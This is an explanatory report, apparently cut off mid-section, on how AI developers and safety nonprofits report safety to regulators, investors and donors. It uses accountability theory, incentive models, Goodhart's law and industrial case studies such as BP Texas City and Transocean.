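# Safety Reporting by AI Organisations: Proxy Deliverables, Upward Accountability and Measured Results

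## What is upward accountability, and what is a proxy deliverable?

In safety reporting, organisations that build or study artificial intelligence (AI) systems tell outsiders what harm those systems could do and what the organisations have done to prevent it. AI developers, the companies that train and sell the models, report to regulators and investors. AI safety nonprofits, which do research, test models or train people for such work, report to their donors. Readers of these reports care whether people come to less harm, but they can rarely observe this and have to judge from documents, test scores and counts of activities.

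The vocabulary for this situation is older than the AI industry. Much of it comes from public administration and from research on development charities, whose donors are also far from where their money is spent.

### Who answers to whom

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) follows earlier scholarship in tracing the modern concept to the reign of William I, who in 1085 required the property holders of England to render a count of what they owned. The term now covers almost any good conduct by the powerful, so Bovens defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

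A forum can be a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences range from a fine to a ruined career, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot punish an agency but can expose its failings to a parliament that has the power to act. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, since otherwise the actor is just supplying information.

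He separates accountability from transparency for the same reason, since a government can open its files to everyone without any particular body having to examine them. The distinction applies to AI with little adjustment. A developer that posts test results on its website, under no obligation and for no particular reader, is transparent. It is accountable if a regulator can demand those results, question it about them and fine it for an omission, though the document may be identical in both cases.

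In *Too Close for Comfort?*, Edwards and Hulme (1996) observed that a nongovernmental organisation (NGO) working in development answers "upwards" to its trustees, donors and host governments, and "downwards" to its partners, beneficiaries, staff and supporters. By the time they wrote, the share of aid that member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sent through NGOs had grown from 0.7 percent in 1975 to at least 5 percent in 1993–94.

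Upward accountability means answering to those who hold money or legal power over an organisation, such as investors, donors and regulators. Edwards and Hulme don't list investors because charities have none. But AbouAssi and Trent (2016), in *NGO Accountability from an NGO Perspective*, attribute upward accountability to control over financial or regulatory resources, and investors control financial resources. Downward accountability means answering to the people whom the work affects. Internal accountability doesn't depend on outside demands and rests on what AbouAssi and Trent, quoting the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, call "felt responsibility" for the mission.

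Upward accountability is stronger than downward accountability. Pilon and Brouard (2022), in *Accountability Theory in Nonprofit Research*, reviewed 29 articles from 25 years of work on nonprofits and found that upward versus downward was by far the most common way to classify accountability. They link the strength of upward accountability to the power to punish. A funder can stop paying and a regulator can withdraw charitable status, while beneficiaries have few ways to penalise a nonprofit.

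Ebrahim (2003), in *Accountability in practice*, had already found the same imbalance when he examined five ways that NGOs account for themselves: reports and disclosure statements, performance assessments and evaluations, participation, self-regulation, and social audits. NGOs and funders had developed upward and external accountability to donors much further than downward and internal accountability. They had also neglected longer-term change in favour of short-term results, a habit he later called "accountability myopia".

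It is less certain whether this does damage. Edwards and Hulme argued that donors' planning and evaluation procedures can put too much weight on short-term quantitative targets, but they called the evidence inconclusive and much of the literature anecdotal, and cited research in which donor pressure made some reporting more accurate. Christensen and Ebrahim (2006), in *How does accountability affect mission?*, studied a single nonprofit that serves immigrants and refugees and concluded that donors' requirements do not necessarily help an organisation achieve its mission. AbouAssi and Trent compared three Lebanese environmental NGOs that shared a donor and found that they reacted differently when the donor shifted its funding. Funding seems to pull organisations towards whatever the funder asks to see, but they differ in how far they give way.

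Having several overseers does not solve the problem. Edwards and Hulme pointed out that an organisation with many overseers may be asked to account for itself too much, because the demands add up, or too little, because each overseer assumes that another is looking closely. An AI developer could easily be asked too little. For example, an investor might take a regulator's silence as approval when the regulator has filed the papers without examining them.

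### From inputs to impact

Evaluators of aid projects use a "results chain" with five links to describe what an organisation answers for. INTRAC, a nonprofit that advises civil society organisations, illustrates it with a farming project in its guide *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2023). The inputs are seeds, transport and staff time. The activities are delivering the seeds and running the training. The outputs are the seeds distributed and the farmers trained. The outcomes are that farmers plant the seeds, harvest the crops and eat or sell them, and the impact is a better standard of living in the long term. The definitions go back to an OECD glossary of 2002, and according to the foreword of the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), people now use the concepts widely outside development aid.

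An output is something an organisation produces, such as a report, a test run or a training course. An outcome is a change in the world that the output is meant to bring about, such as fewer harmful incidents. INTRAC distinguishes the two by control. An organisation largely controls its outputs, whereas outcomes depend on what other people do next. For example, a project can deliver seeds on time that nobody plants. INTRAC warns against monitoring only what a project delivers and assuming that good delivery will bring about the desired change by itself, which it says is rarely a safe assumption.

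Suppose an AI laboratory reports 500 hours of adversarial testing, in which people attack a model to find ways around its safeguards, before it releases the model. The inputs are the testers' pay, computing time and access to the model. The activity is attacking the model. The outputs are the 500 completed hours and a list of, say, 40 weaknesses. The outcomes are that engineers repair the weaknesses, the repairs hold in the released version, and users who want dangerous help get it less often. The impact is that fewer people come to harm over the years.

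The reader of the laboratory's report wants to know how often the released model causes harm. That is a rate:

harm rate = harmful incidents ÷ exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred, such as the number of conversations. Suppose two laboratories each report 500 hours of testing and 40 weaknesses found, and each has a model that handles 100 million conversations a month. The first laboratory repaired 36 of its weaknesses, and 200 conversations a month lead to harm, a rate of 2 per million. The second repaired 4, and 2,000 conversations a month lead to harm, a rate of 20 per million. The two laboratories report the same hours and number of weaknesses, but the second's rate of harm is ten times higher.

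Readers would have learned more from the number of repairs that held up on retesting, which the laboratory could have supplied before release. INTRAC likewise recommends checking an early outcome in the farm example, namely whether farmers have planted the seeds. Planting does not prove that anyone will live better, but if the fields are bare, the staff find out while they can still act.

The line between activities and outputs in the chain can be ambiguous, which causes trouble in practice. INTRAC notes that digging a well is an activity and the finished well is an output, but that sometimes an activity and an output differ only in wording. For example, "500 hours of testing" sounds like an output but measures effort.

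Whether a result is an output or an outcome also depends on which organisation is reporting it. If a charity operates on patients' eyes, the operations are its output, but if it trains a partner's surgeons, the training is its output and the operations are an outcome. Similarly, when an AI safety nonprofit designs a test for dangerous capabilities and a developer adopts it, the nonprofit can honestly report the adoption as an outcome, because another organisation changed its behaviour. For the developer, running the test is an output. A donor who reads "outcome" in the nonprofit's grant report may still learn nothing about whether the test reduced harm.

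### Proxies and proxy deliverables

A proxy is a quantity or document that people use in place of an outcome that is hard to observe. The 500 hours are a proxy for a low harm rate. A proxy deliverable is an output that an organisation gives to a funder, investor or regulator, who accepts it as evidence of an outcome. The phrase is descriptive and has no settled definition in the literature on accountability and evaluation, though evaluators commonly call an output a "deliverable".

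Whether a document is a proxy deliverable depends on what the reader accepts it as evidence of. A list of published papers is a proxy deliverable if a donor accepts it as evidence that AI has become safer, but not if the donor accepts it only as proof that the papers exist. The same document can therefore be a proxy deliverable for one reader and plain information for another, even if the organisation that wrote it claimed nothing beyond the facts.

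Using proxies is legitimate, since some harms are too rare to count and others would appear only after the reader has to make a decision. A proxy's usefulness depends on how closely it moves with the outcome, which depends partly on who chose it. Ebrahim (2006), in *Placing the Normative Logics of Accountability in “Thick” Perspective*, describes a common complaint that nonprofits tend to report performance measures that are easy to quantify. These measures are said to serve donors, who need to show within an annual budget cycle that they funded a success, better than managers, who have to decide what to do. Ebrahim does not present this as a measured result, but readers can have an incentive to accept such measures, since a donor who has to justify a grant to a board may be content with one that shows improvement.

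### What three readers want, and what they can check

Four kinds of document matter most in the AI case. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, safeguards and known problems. A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the overall risk from its models. A prospectus is the document a company gives possible buyers when it offers shares or other securities to the public, describing its business, its finances and the risks to both. Nonprofits mostly write grant reports and annual reviews.

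The readers of these documents want different things and can do different things about a bad answer. Their exact powers depend on the law and the contract, but the general pattern is as follows.

| Relation | What the reader wants to know | What the reader can check | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to regulator | How likely the models are to harm the public | Whether the developer has filed what the law requires; internal records, where the law gives access | Fine the developer, order corrections, sometimes restrict a product |
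| Developer to investor | What an accident, a lawsuit or a new law could cost the company | Audited accounts, disclosed risks, management's answers to questions | Sell or withhold capital, vote against directors, sue over misleading statements |
| Nonprofit to donor | Whether the grant made AI less dangerous | Spending, publications, courses held, the opinion of others in the field | Decline to renew, attach conditions, sometimes reclaim money |

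In each relation, the reader can check outputs far more easily than outcomes, and penalties tend to depend on what the reader can check. A regulator can establish in an afternoon that a required document is missing, but it would need its own tests or good incident data to establish that a model is more dangerous than its developer claims.

The investor's question also differs in kind from the regulator's. An investor has a financial reason to care about harm that costs the company money. Harm to strangers who never sue and never find out what happened to them may not affect the share price, so a company can fully answer the investor's question in its prospectus and still tell the public little. The donor asks about the public's safety, but a grant can affect it only indirectly, through researchers, developers and users.

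### How a report and the facts can part

A report can mislead its reader in three ways, and the 500 hours can illustrate all of them.

A safety report can be false, for example if the laboratory tested for 300 hours but reported 500. Time sheets or a tester willing to talk would expose this. Courts and regulators have long experience with false statements, and the penalties can be severe.

A report can be true but selective. The testers worked 500 hours, but in the last 20 they found a method that defeated every safeguard, and the laboratory left that out. Edwards and Hulme traced this behaviour partly to competition for contracts, which encourages NGOs to treat information as public relations, "releasing the good and hiding the bad". Checking each sentence will not reveal the omission, because each is accurate. The reader has to ask what else the testers found and be entitled to an answer,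 which is why Bovens includes the forum's right to ask questions in his definition of accountability.

Finally, a report can be true and complete, but about the wrong thing. Suppose the testers worked 500 hours and the laboratory published its method and every finding, but the testers only typed short requests in English. If most of the harm arises when users leave the model to work alone for hours with access to their files and email, the testing missed most of the danger. The laboratory may sincerely believe that its testing covers it. This can happen without anyone intending it, through Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) or decoupling (a gap between the policy an organisation displays and what it does or achieves).

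A report that is true and complete but covers the wrong thing is the hardest of these to detect. An auditor will find that it matches the laboratory's records, and a regulator who asks for the missing findings will learn that there are none. An expert who reads the method might suspect that it misses the danger, but confirming this takes a separate measurement of how often the released model causes harm. The reader accepted the hours as evidence because that measurement was not available.

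## Why do reports drift from results when nobody lies?

Economists and sociologists have described four mechanisms by which an honest and complete report can still mislead readers about harm. People can shift effort to visible work, a measure can reward the wrong mix of work, pressure on a measure can stop it from tracking the outcome, and organisations can adopt whatever outsiders expect to see. Economists have also worked out when an organisation can withhold a bad result without making readers suspicious. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about another.

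### Effort moves to visible work

*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), by the management scholar Steven Kerr, collects examples of organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. Universities, for instance, hope that professors will teach well but promote them mainly for research, so professors have reason to neglect their teaching. Kerr blamed such reward systems partly on managers' attraction to objective criteria and to behaviour that is easy to see.

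Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled the problem mathematically. In their model, an agent does several tasks for a principal, and the more attention it gives to one, the harder it becomes to attend to the others. A reward for one task therefore draws effort away from the rest. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

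Suppose an AI laboratory has 10 units of effort to divide between visible work a, such as the testing hours it reports, and hidden work b, such as finding out why a safeguard failed. Suppose its safety is √(ab), so neither kind of work is useful without the other. With 5 units on each, safety is √(5 × 5) = 5. A funder then starts to judge the laboratory by a, and the laboratory moves to 9 units of visible work and 1 of hidden work. The reported figure rises by 80 percent, while safety falls to √(9 × 1) = 3.

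Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that it can be best not to reward the measurable task at all. They consider a homeowner who hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. For a fixed wage, the contractor will do a certain amount of work and divide it however the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all their effort into finishing on time, and the job is worthless without any attention to detail. The homeowner therefore does better to pay a fixed wage, even if the contractor is indifferent to financial risk.

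This result is so stark because the contractor finds an hour on one task exactly as burdensome as an hour on the other. In the more general model, work on one task can also make the other easier. A tester who finds a weakness in a safeguard may have already done much of the work of repairing it, in which case a reward for finding weaknesses also produces repairs. Whether visible work crowds out hidden work or makes it easier is therefore an empirical question for each organisation.

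The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from the contracts firms choose. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, when they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither shows directly that hidden work suffers when firms reward visible work.

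One remedy, based on the model, is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI laboratory could have one team run the tests it reports and another investigate failures. Pressure for more testing would then not take up the investigators' time, although managers could still move money between the teams.

### The measure rewards the wrong mix of work

A measure can misdirect an organisation even when its tasks don't compete for attention. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk, and applies the idea to research laboratories and nonprofits, among others. Distortion can be expressed geometrically, and *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) sets out the algebra.

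Suppose an organisation puts effort e = (e₁, e₂) into two tasks. Each unit of effort is worth f₁ to the funder on the first task and f₂ on the second, so the total value is f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂. The funder can't observe this value, so it relies on a measure g·e, which may weight the tasks differently. Effort costs the organisation ½(e₁² + e₂²), and the funder pays it a fixed sum plus s for every unit of the measure.

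The organisation chooses the effort that maximises its pay minus its cost:

s(g·e) − ½|e|², which gives e = sg

Its effort therefore follows the measure's weights, whatever the funder values. The surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, is then:

s(f·g) − ½s²|g|²

This is greatest when s = (f·g)/|g|². Substituting that rate of pay gives the best surplus the funder can obtain with the measure:

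(f·g)²/(2|g|²) = ½|f|²cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between f and g. If the measure weights the tasks as the funder does, the angle is zero and the surplus reaches its maximum of ½|f|². If the vectors are at right angles, the measure is useless. Three measures compare as follows when f = (3, 4).

| Measure g | Effort it produces | Best surplus | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the true weights | (3, 4) | 12.5 | 100% |
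| (1, 1), both tasks equally | (3.5, 3.5) | 12.25 | 98% |
| (1, 0), the first task only | (3, 0) | 4.5 | 36% |

A funder therefore loses very little by weighting the tasks slightly wrong, but a great deal by leaving out an important one. For an AI laboratory, a crude count of both testing and repairs could be far more useful than a refined measure of testing alone.

The formula assumes that the measure contains no random noise, that the organisation is risk-neutral (it doesn't mind uncertainty in its income), and that the two tasks are equally hard and don't affect each other. Budde shows that if the organisation dislikes risk, noise multiplies the surplus by 1/(1 + rσ²/|g|²), where r is how strongly it dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose a funder could pay by actual harm prevented, so that g = (3, 4), but incidents are so rare that the count is mostly luck and rσ²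 = 25. The factor is then one half and the surplus drops to 6.25, below the 12.25 from a noise-free count of both tasks. This is an argument for using proxies when serious harm is rare.

The angle can also be misleading when tasks interact. In Budde's example of two tasks that make each other easier, the simple formula implies that a measure achieves half of the maximum surplus, but the correct share is three quarters. In *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, Schnedler (2008) found that the best measure gives extra weight to tasks that the agent finds easy. A funder therefore needs to know how hard each task is for the agent as well as how much it is worth.

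### An imperfect measure can still beat none

Funders and regulators still have reason to measure. In the model with the angle, an organisation with no measure to meet makes no effort and produces no surplus, so even the measure that ignores the second task is worth having. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a different conclusion in the contractor's case because they assume that people do some useful work without a bonus. They point out that this assumption matters a great deal when there are several tasks, but little when there is only one.

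The disagreement is about how much an organisation would do unprompted and how much more it does under pressure. In the earlier example, the laboratory that moved from an even split to nine parts visible work and one part hidden has a safety level of 0.3 times its total effort. It needs more than 16.7 units of effort to exceed its original safety level of 5, so the measure improves safety only if it raises total effort by more than two thirds.

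The strength of the incentive matters too. With f = (3, 4) and a measure of the first task only, the best rate of pay is s = 3. At s = 6 the organisation works so hard on the first task that its costs equal the benefit, and at any higher rate the funder and the organisation would together be better off with no measure.

A legal duty to test could therefore help a lot when a developer would otherwise hardly test. A nonprofit whose staff already care about the mission is closer to the contractor on a fixed wage, and a donor could easily make it less useful by tying the renewal of its grant to the number of papers it produces.

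### Pressure breaks the statistical link

A measure can also track an outcome well for years, then stop once people rely on it. Central banks setting monetary policy had found stable statistical relationships between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that such relationships tend to collapse when officials use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, about measures that become targets, in 1997.

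Goodhart's law concerns an indicator's loss of information. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that heavy use of an indicator in social decisions corrupts the indicator and also damages the activity it is supposed to monitor. Achievement tests may be a good guide to what pupils know under ordinary teaching, but when teachers aim at the scores, the tests become less informative and the teaching gets worse, which harms the pupils.

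*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a measure and its goal can fail. All four apply to AI testing, and they call for different responses.

The "regressional" variant comes from selection. If a donor picks the laboratory with the highest safety score, it probably picks one that was lucky as well as safe. If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, a laboratory that scores 20 points above average can be expected to be only 10 points safer than average. This happens even if nobody changes their behaviour, and the donor can correct for it by retesting.

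In the "extremal" variant, the relationship holds only within the observed range. Harm may fall as testing rises from 50 to 500 hours, but by 5,000 hours the testers may be repeating themselves. The "causal" variant arises when the measure and the outcome share a cause. If careful engineers both test for longer and build safer models, a careless laboratory gains little by buying more testing hours.

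The "adversarial" variant involves people who know the measure and have their own aims. A developer might train a model on questions that resemble a published safety test, which raises the score but leaves the model as dangerous as before. This is gaming, which means raising a reported measure without a matching gain in the outcome. Gaming doesn't require a false statement, since the model does achieve the score.

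The damage from optimising a proxy may not show at first. In reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it with a numerical score, training to raise a proxy can improve performance on the true goal for a while and then worsen it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* traces this reversal to limits on what the system can do. When training reaches such a limit, it has to change direction, and the new direction can lead away from the true goal.

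The laboratory with 10 units of effort can follow the same path. Suppose it starts with 2 units of visible work, 5 of hidden work and 3 idle, which gives a safety level of about 3.2. Under pressure to test more, it first uses the idle effort, and safety rises to 5. After that, extra testing has to come out of hidden work, and by the time 9 units are visible and 1 is hidden, safety has fallen to 3. A funder who evaluated the measure after the first year would have found that it worked.

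### Organisations display what outsiders expect

Each mechanism above involves a quantity that somebody tries to raise. *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, describes a gap that can arise without any measurement. They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, plans and procedures because society regards them as the marks of a proper organisation. Having them brings legitimacy, which brings money and staff, whether or not the procedures help with the work.

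Such procedures can get in the way of the work, so organisations keep them for display and let staff work in other ways. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and it lasts because people avoid close inspection and trust one another to act in good faith. Meyer and Rowan also noticed that organisations describe their results using measures that are hard to fail. Schools count the students they have taught and hospitals count the patients they have treated, without showing that anyone has learned or recovered.

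Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). Policy–practice decoupling occurs when an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't follow it. Means–ends decoupling occurs when it follows the policy, but the policy doesn't produce the intended outcome. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a test before every release. Skipping the test when a deadline is close would be policy–practice decoupling. Running it every time would be means–ends decoupling if the test has no bearing on how the model behaves with customers.

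An inspector who compares the policy with the developer's records can find the skipped tests, but would approve a developer that runs a useless test on schedule. That approval might make readers more confident. Stricter enforcement can therefore turn policy–practice decoupling into means–ends decoupling without reducing harm. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) discusses an article by Frank Wijen on this tension between compliance and achievement in sustainability standards. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly calls for research on what companies' social programmes do for society and the environment, whereas earlier work examined whether companies carried them out.

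A developer can also close a gap between policy and practice by weakening the policy. This is one reason researchers have begun to look for silent revisions, which are material changes to a safety framework that the developer does not identify when describing the revision.

Decoupling policy from practice isn't always deliberate. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies, drawing on 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without anyone planning it. Outsiders therefore can't infer bad faith from a gap.

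In some organisations, nobody is in a position to see the gap between reports and results. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached this conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed seven crew members. She found that NASA managers had largely followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's division of labour, hierarchy and paperwork keep people from understanding what is happening. Specialists know their own part, each summary passed up to management drops some detail, and outside overseers depend on the organisation for their information. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the booster rockets argued against launching in cold weather, but the senior officials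 who gave the final approval did not hear about it.

An AI laboratory could easily have the same problem. One team may know that the testers typed only short requests, and another that customers leave the model to work alone for hours, but no one puts the two facts together. Whistleblower protection helps when an employee knows that the published policy is a sham, but much less when no employee knows enough to see the problem. The laboratory would then have to give someone the job of combining what its teams know.

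### Why readers let silence pass

If a laboratory leaves a known problem out of its report, readers might treat the silence as bad news. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that under certain conditions they would, and that organisations would then disclose everything.

Suppose four laboratories have safety scores of 90, 70, 40 and 10, and readers know these scores but not which laboratory has which. If all four stay silent, readers credit each with the average, 52.5. The laboratory with 90 can do better by publishing its score. The other three then average 40, so the laboratory with 70 publishes too. The last two average 25, so the laboratory with 40 also publishes. Readers can then work out that the only silent laboratory scored 10. Economists call this process "unravelling".

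The argument that organisations will voluntarily disclose all their results assumes that readers can trust what is disclosed, that disclosure costs nothing, and that readers know every organisation has a result to disclose. Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some organisations have no result, readers can't tell whether a silent organisation has none or is withholding a bad one.

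Suppose that 100 laboratories have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that 25 of them, chosen at random, have never run the test. Of the 75 that have, the 25 with scores below about 33 stay silent. Their average score is about 17, while the untested laboratories would average 50. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they assume that every silent laboratory would score about 33, which benefits the weak laboratories that withheld their results. If only 1 laboratory in 100 had not run the test, only tested laboratories with scores below about 9 would benefit from staying silent.

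A regulator could therefore improve disclosure by requiring every developer to run a specified test and confirm that it has done so, even if developers didn't have to publish their scores. Developers would still be free to skip other tests if they expected bad results. Dye's model leaves out this choice because it assumes that chance determines who has evidence.

### How to tell the mechanisms apart

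Most of these explanations are consistent with a rising test score and an unchanged rate of harm. To find out which one applies, an investigator needs to look inside the organisation and compare the periods before and after the measure began to matter.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort moved to visible work | Time or money for hidden work fell after outsiders began to use the measure | Hidden work held steady or grew |
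| The measure rewards the wrong mix | Hidden work was already scarce and stayed scarce while visible work grew | The measure covers all the important tasks in roughly the right proportions |
| Pressure broke the link | The measure tracked harm until it became a target | The measure never tracked harm |
| Staff don't follow the policy | Records show that staff skipped required steps | Records show full compliance |
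| The policy doesn't work | Staff comply fully, yet harm is no lower than without the policy | Harm falls when compliance improves |
| Structural secrecy | Several teams each held part of the evidence and nobody combined it | A manager had all the evidence before the report went out |
| Selective disclosure | Internal results are worse than the published ones | The report includes every result |

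Some of these comparisons need an extra experiment. If an investigator gives a model new questions of the same kind and difficulty and its score drops sharply, the developer has probably fitted the model to the old questions, deliberately or by accident. If the score stays about the same while harm continues, the test more likely measures the wrong thing. The distribution of results can also reveal problems. English ambulance services had a target of reaching urgent cases within eight minutes, and a suspicious number of recorded times fell just inside it.

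More than one explanation can apply to the same organisation. A laboratory might move staff to the visible work its funder measures, lose the people who understood the hidden work, and end up with nobody who could say what its tests had missed. An investigator arriving then would find structural secrecy, but could not trace it to the funder's choice of measure without earlier staffing records.

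## What happened when hazardous industries and public services were judged by proxies?

After a disaster, investigators and regulators can often demand the internal records that explain how a reported measure came to differ from the facts. They did so after a refinery explosion, a drilling-rig blowout and the loss of a military aircraft. English health inspectors examined ambulance response times in a similar way, though no disaster had occurred. In all four cases, people with authority over an organisation had accepted a figure or a document as evidence of safety or good care.

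### BP Texas City: injury rates and an explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that a drain valve stayed closed for over three hours while a distillation tower filled with flammable liquid. The normal level was six and a half feet. A miscalibrated instrument showed the level below nine feet and falling when it had reached 158 feet. The liquid overflowed through a drum that vented to the open air, and an idling truck ignited the vapour. Fifteen people in or near temporary trailers died, and 180 were injured.

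The Board concluded that BP's executives had relied too heavily on injury statistics to judge the safety of their plants. On the Board's recommendation, BP had already set up and paid for an independent inquiry led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that BP had mistakenly taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions) was acceptable.

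The two kinds of safety depend on different equipment and work, so reducing injuries can leave the risk of an explosion unchanged. Most workplace injuries are falls, strains, cuts and the like, and a company can reduce them with handrails, gloves and stricter driving rules. A refinery avoids explosions by keeping flammable liquids inside its vessels, which requires accurate gauges, working alarms, large enough relief valves and enough staff to monitor them.

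The injury rate also leaves out near misses. A vapour cloud that drifts away without igniting injures nobody, so it isn't counted, although it may be the best warning a refinery gets. The drum at Texas City had released flammable vapour in eight known incidents before the explosion, and the refinery had investigated only three.

BP's managers tried to improve safety between 2002 and 2005. According to the Board, they concentrated on slips, trips, falls and vehicle accidents while process safety continued to deteriorate. This looks like the shift towards visible work that the multitask model predicts, but the Board gave more weight to spending cuts. BP ordered its refineries to cut fixed spending by 25 percent in 1999, and its executives challenged them to cut another 25 percent in 2004. The injury rate gave executives a reason to think the plants were still safe, though it probably did not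 cause the decline in process safety.

They also had plenty of evidence that the plants were not. A BP study in 2002 found "serious concerns about the potential for a major site accident", and executives in London received the audits that followed. A legally required study of the tower's relief system was 13 years overdue. The refinery's maintenance software let staff close work orders for repairs nobody had made. The site's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". These warnings did reach senior people, so structural secrecy explains only part of this case.

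### Transocean's best year

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that Transocean owned and operated for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees, and oil from the well caused the largest offshore spill in US history. Less than a year later, in its annual proxy statement, which tells shareholders about executive pay and other matters before they vote, Transocean acknowledged the "tragic loss of life" but claimed an "exemplary statistical safety record" and "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history".

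The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates company disclosures in the United States, asked for the basis of the claim. In its reply of 13 May, Transocean (2011) set out two measures:

total recordable incident rate = recordable incidents × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

total potential severity rate = sum of severity values × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A recordable incident is any work-related injury or illness that needs more than first aid, so a death counts the same as a cut that needs stitches. The severity rate distinguishes between them by giving each incident a value for the harm it could have done, from 1 for first aid to 30 for a death.

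| Measure | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident rate | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Severity rate | 32.79 | 34.01 | 41.49 | 35.35 |
| Employee deaths | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Transocean's incident rate fell every year while deaths rose. Four years with so few deaths cannot establish a trend, especially as the company took over a competitor's fleet during the period, but they show that deaths have little effect on the rate. Employees worked about 40.4 million hours in 2010, so nine deaths added less than 0.05 to the rate.

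The severity rate was little better, because Transocean averaged it over about 130 rigs. The Deepwater Horizon's own rate was 677.7, but its employees had worked only 113,032 hours that year. The rate for the rest of the fleet was about 33.5, so the explosion raised the company's figure by less than 2 points, to 35.35, which was still below the target of 38.0. With the same hours worked, Transocean would have met its target even if another 17 employees had died.

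Transocean's claim to a record year also needed qualifying, because its severity rates for 2007 and 2008 were lower than the one for 2010. The company had changed its method in 2009. It told the SEC that the 2008 figure would have been about 43.5 on the new method, but gave no converted figure for 2007. The severity rate also left out anyone who did not work for Transocean, including two of the 11 dead, and neither measure included spilled oil.

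Safety performance determined a quarter of the executives' target cash bonus, split equally between the two rates. The formula gave a safety payout of 115 percent of target. On the chief executive's recommendation, the board's pay committee cancelled the half that depended on the incident rate, which left 67.4 percent. His own safety bonus fell from $239,232 to $139,378. The committee had gone further in earlier years, cancelling the whole safety payout for 2008 after two deaths and the entire cash bonus for 2009 after four. When the SEC asked why it had not done so for 2010, Transocean answered that that year's deaths had led the committee to cancel the incident-rate half despite better statistics across the fleet, which does not explain why the committee paid the other half.

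Transocean first expressed regret for its "insensitive" wording, gCaptain reported. A day later, five executives promised to give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. The bonuses were worth more than $250,000, according to Dittrick in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*. Barr (2011), in *Transocean’s safety-bonus buffoonery*, pointed out that this was only part of the $898,282 in bonuses the five had received.

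Changing the disclosure took longer. In May, Transocean explained its figures in a letter to the SEC but did not change the filing. The SEC kept asking, and in August Transocean proposed a rewrite that explained both formulas but omitted the history of deaths. The SEC objected again. On 22 November 2011, Transocean sent a draft that included the deaths for three years and mentioned that severity rates on individual rigs ranged from zero to 677.7, without naming the rig with the highest rate. The amended annual report, Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), followed three days later. Its business highlights claimed lower rates but no longer claimed a best year. Safety performance still counted for a quarter of the bonus for 2011.

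Shareholders could tell that the original claim was misleading because they had watched the rig burn on television. They would not have had that evidence if the crew had narrowly regained control of the well. The year before, Transocean had reported a "best-ever" incident rate and four deaths in the same sentence, which caused no comparable uproar.

### The eight-minute ambulance

The English National Health Service (NHS) is an example of measurement under much heavier pressure. From 2001 the government published an annual star rating for each NHS organisation, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of organisations that scored badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and examined how it affected the figures.

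One target required ambulance services to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services reached only 40 percent. After the target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst reached nearly 70 percent by the end of that year.

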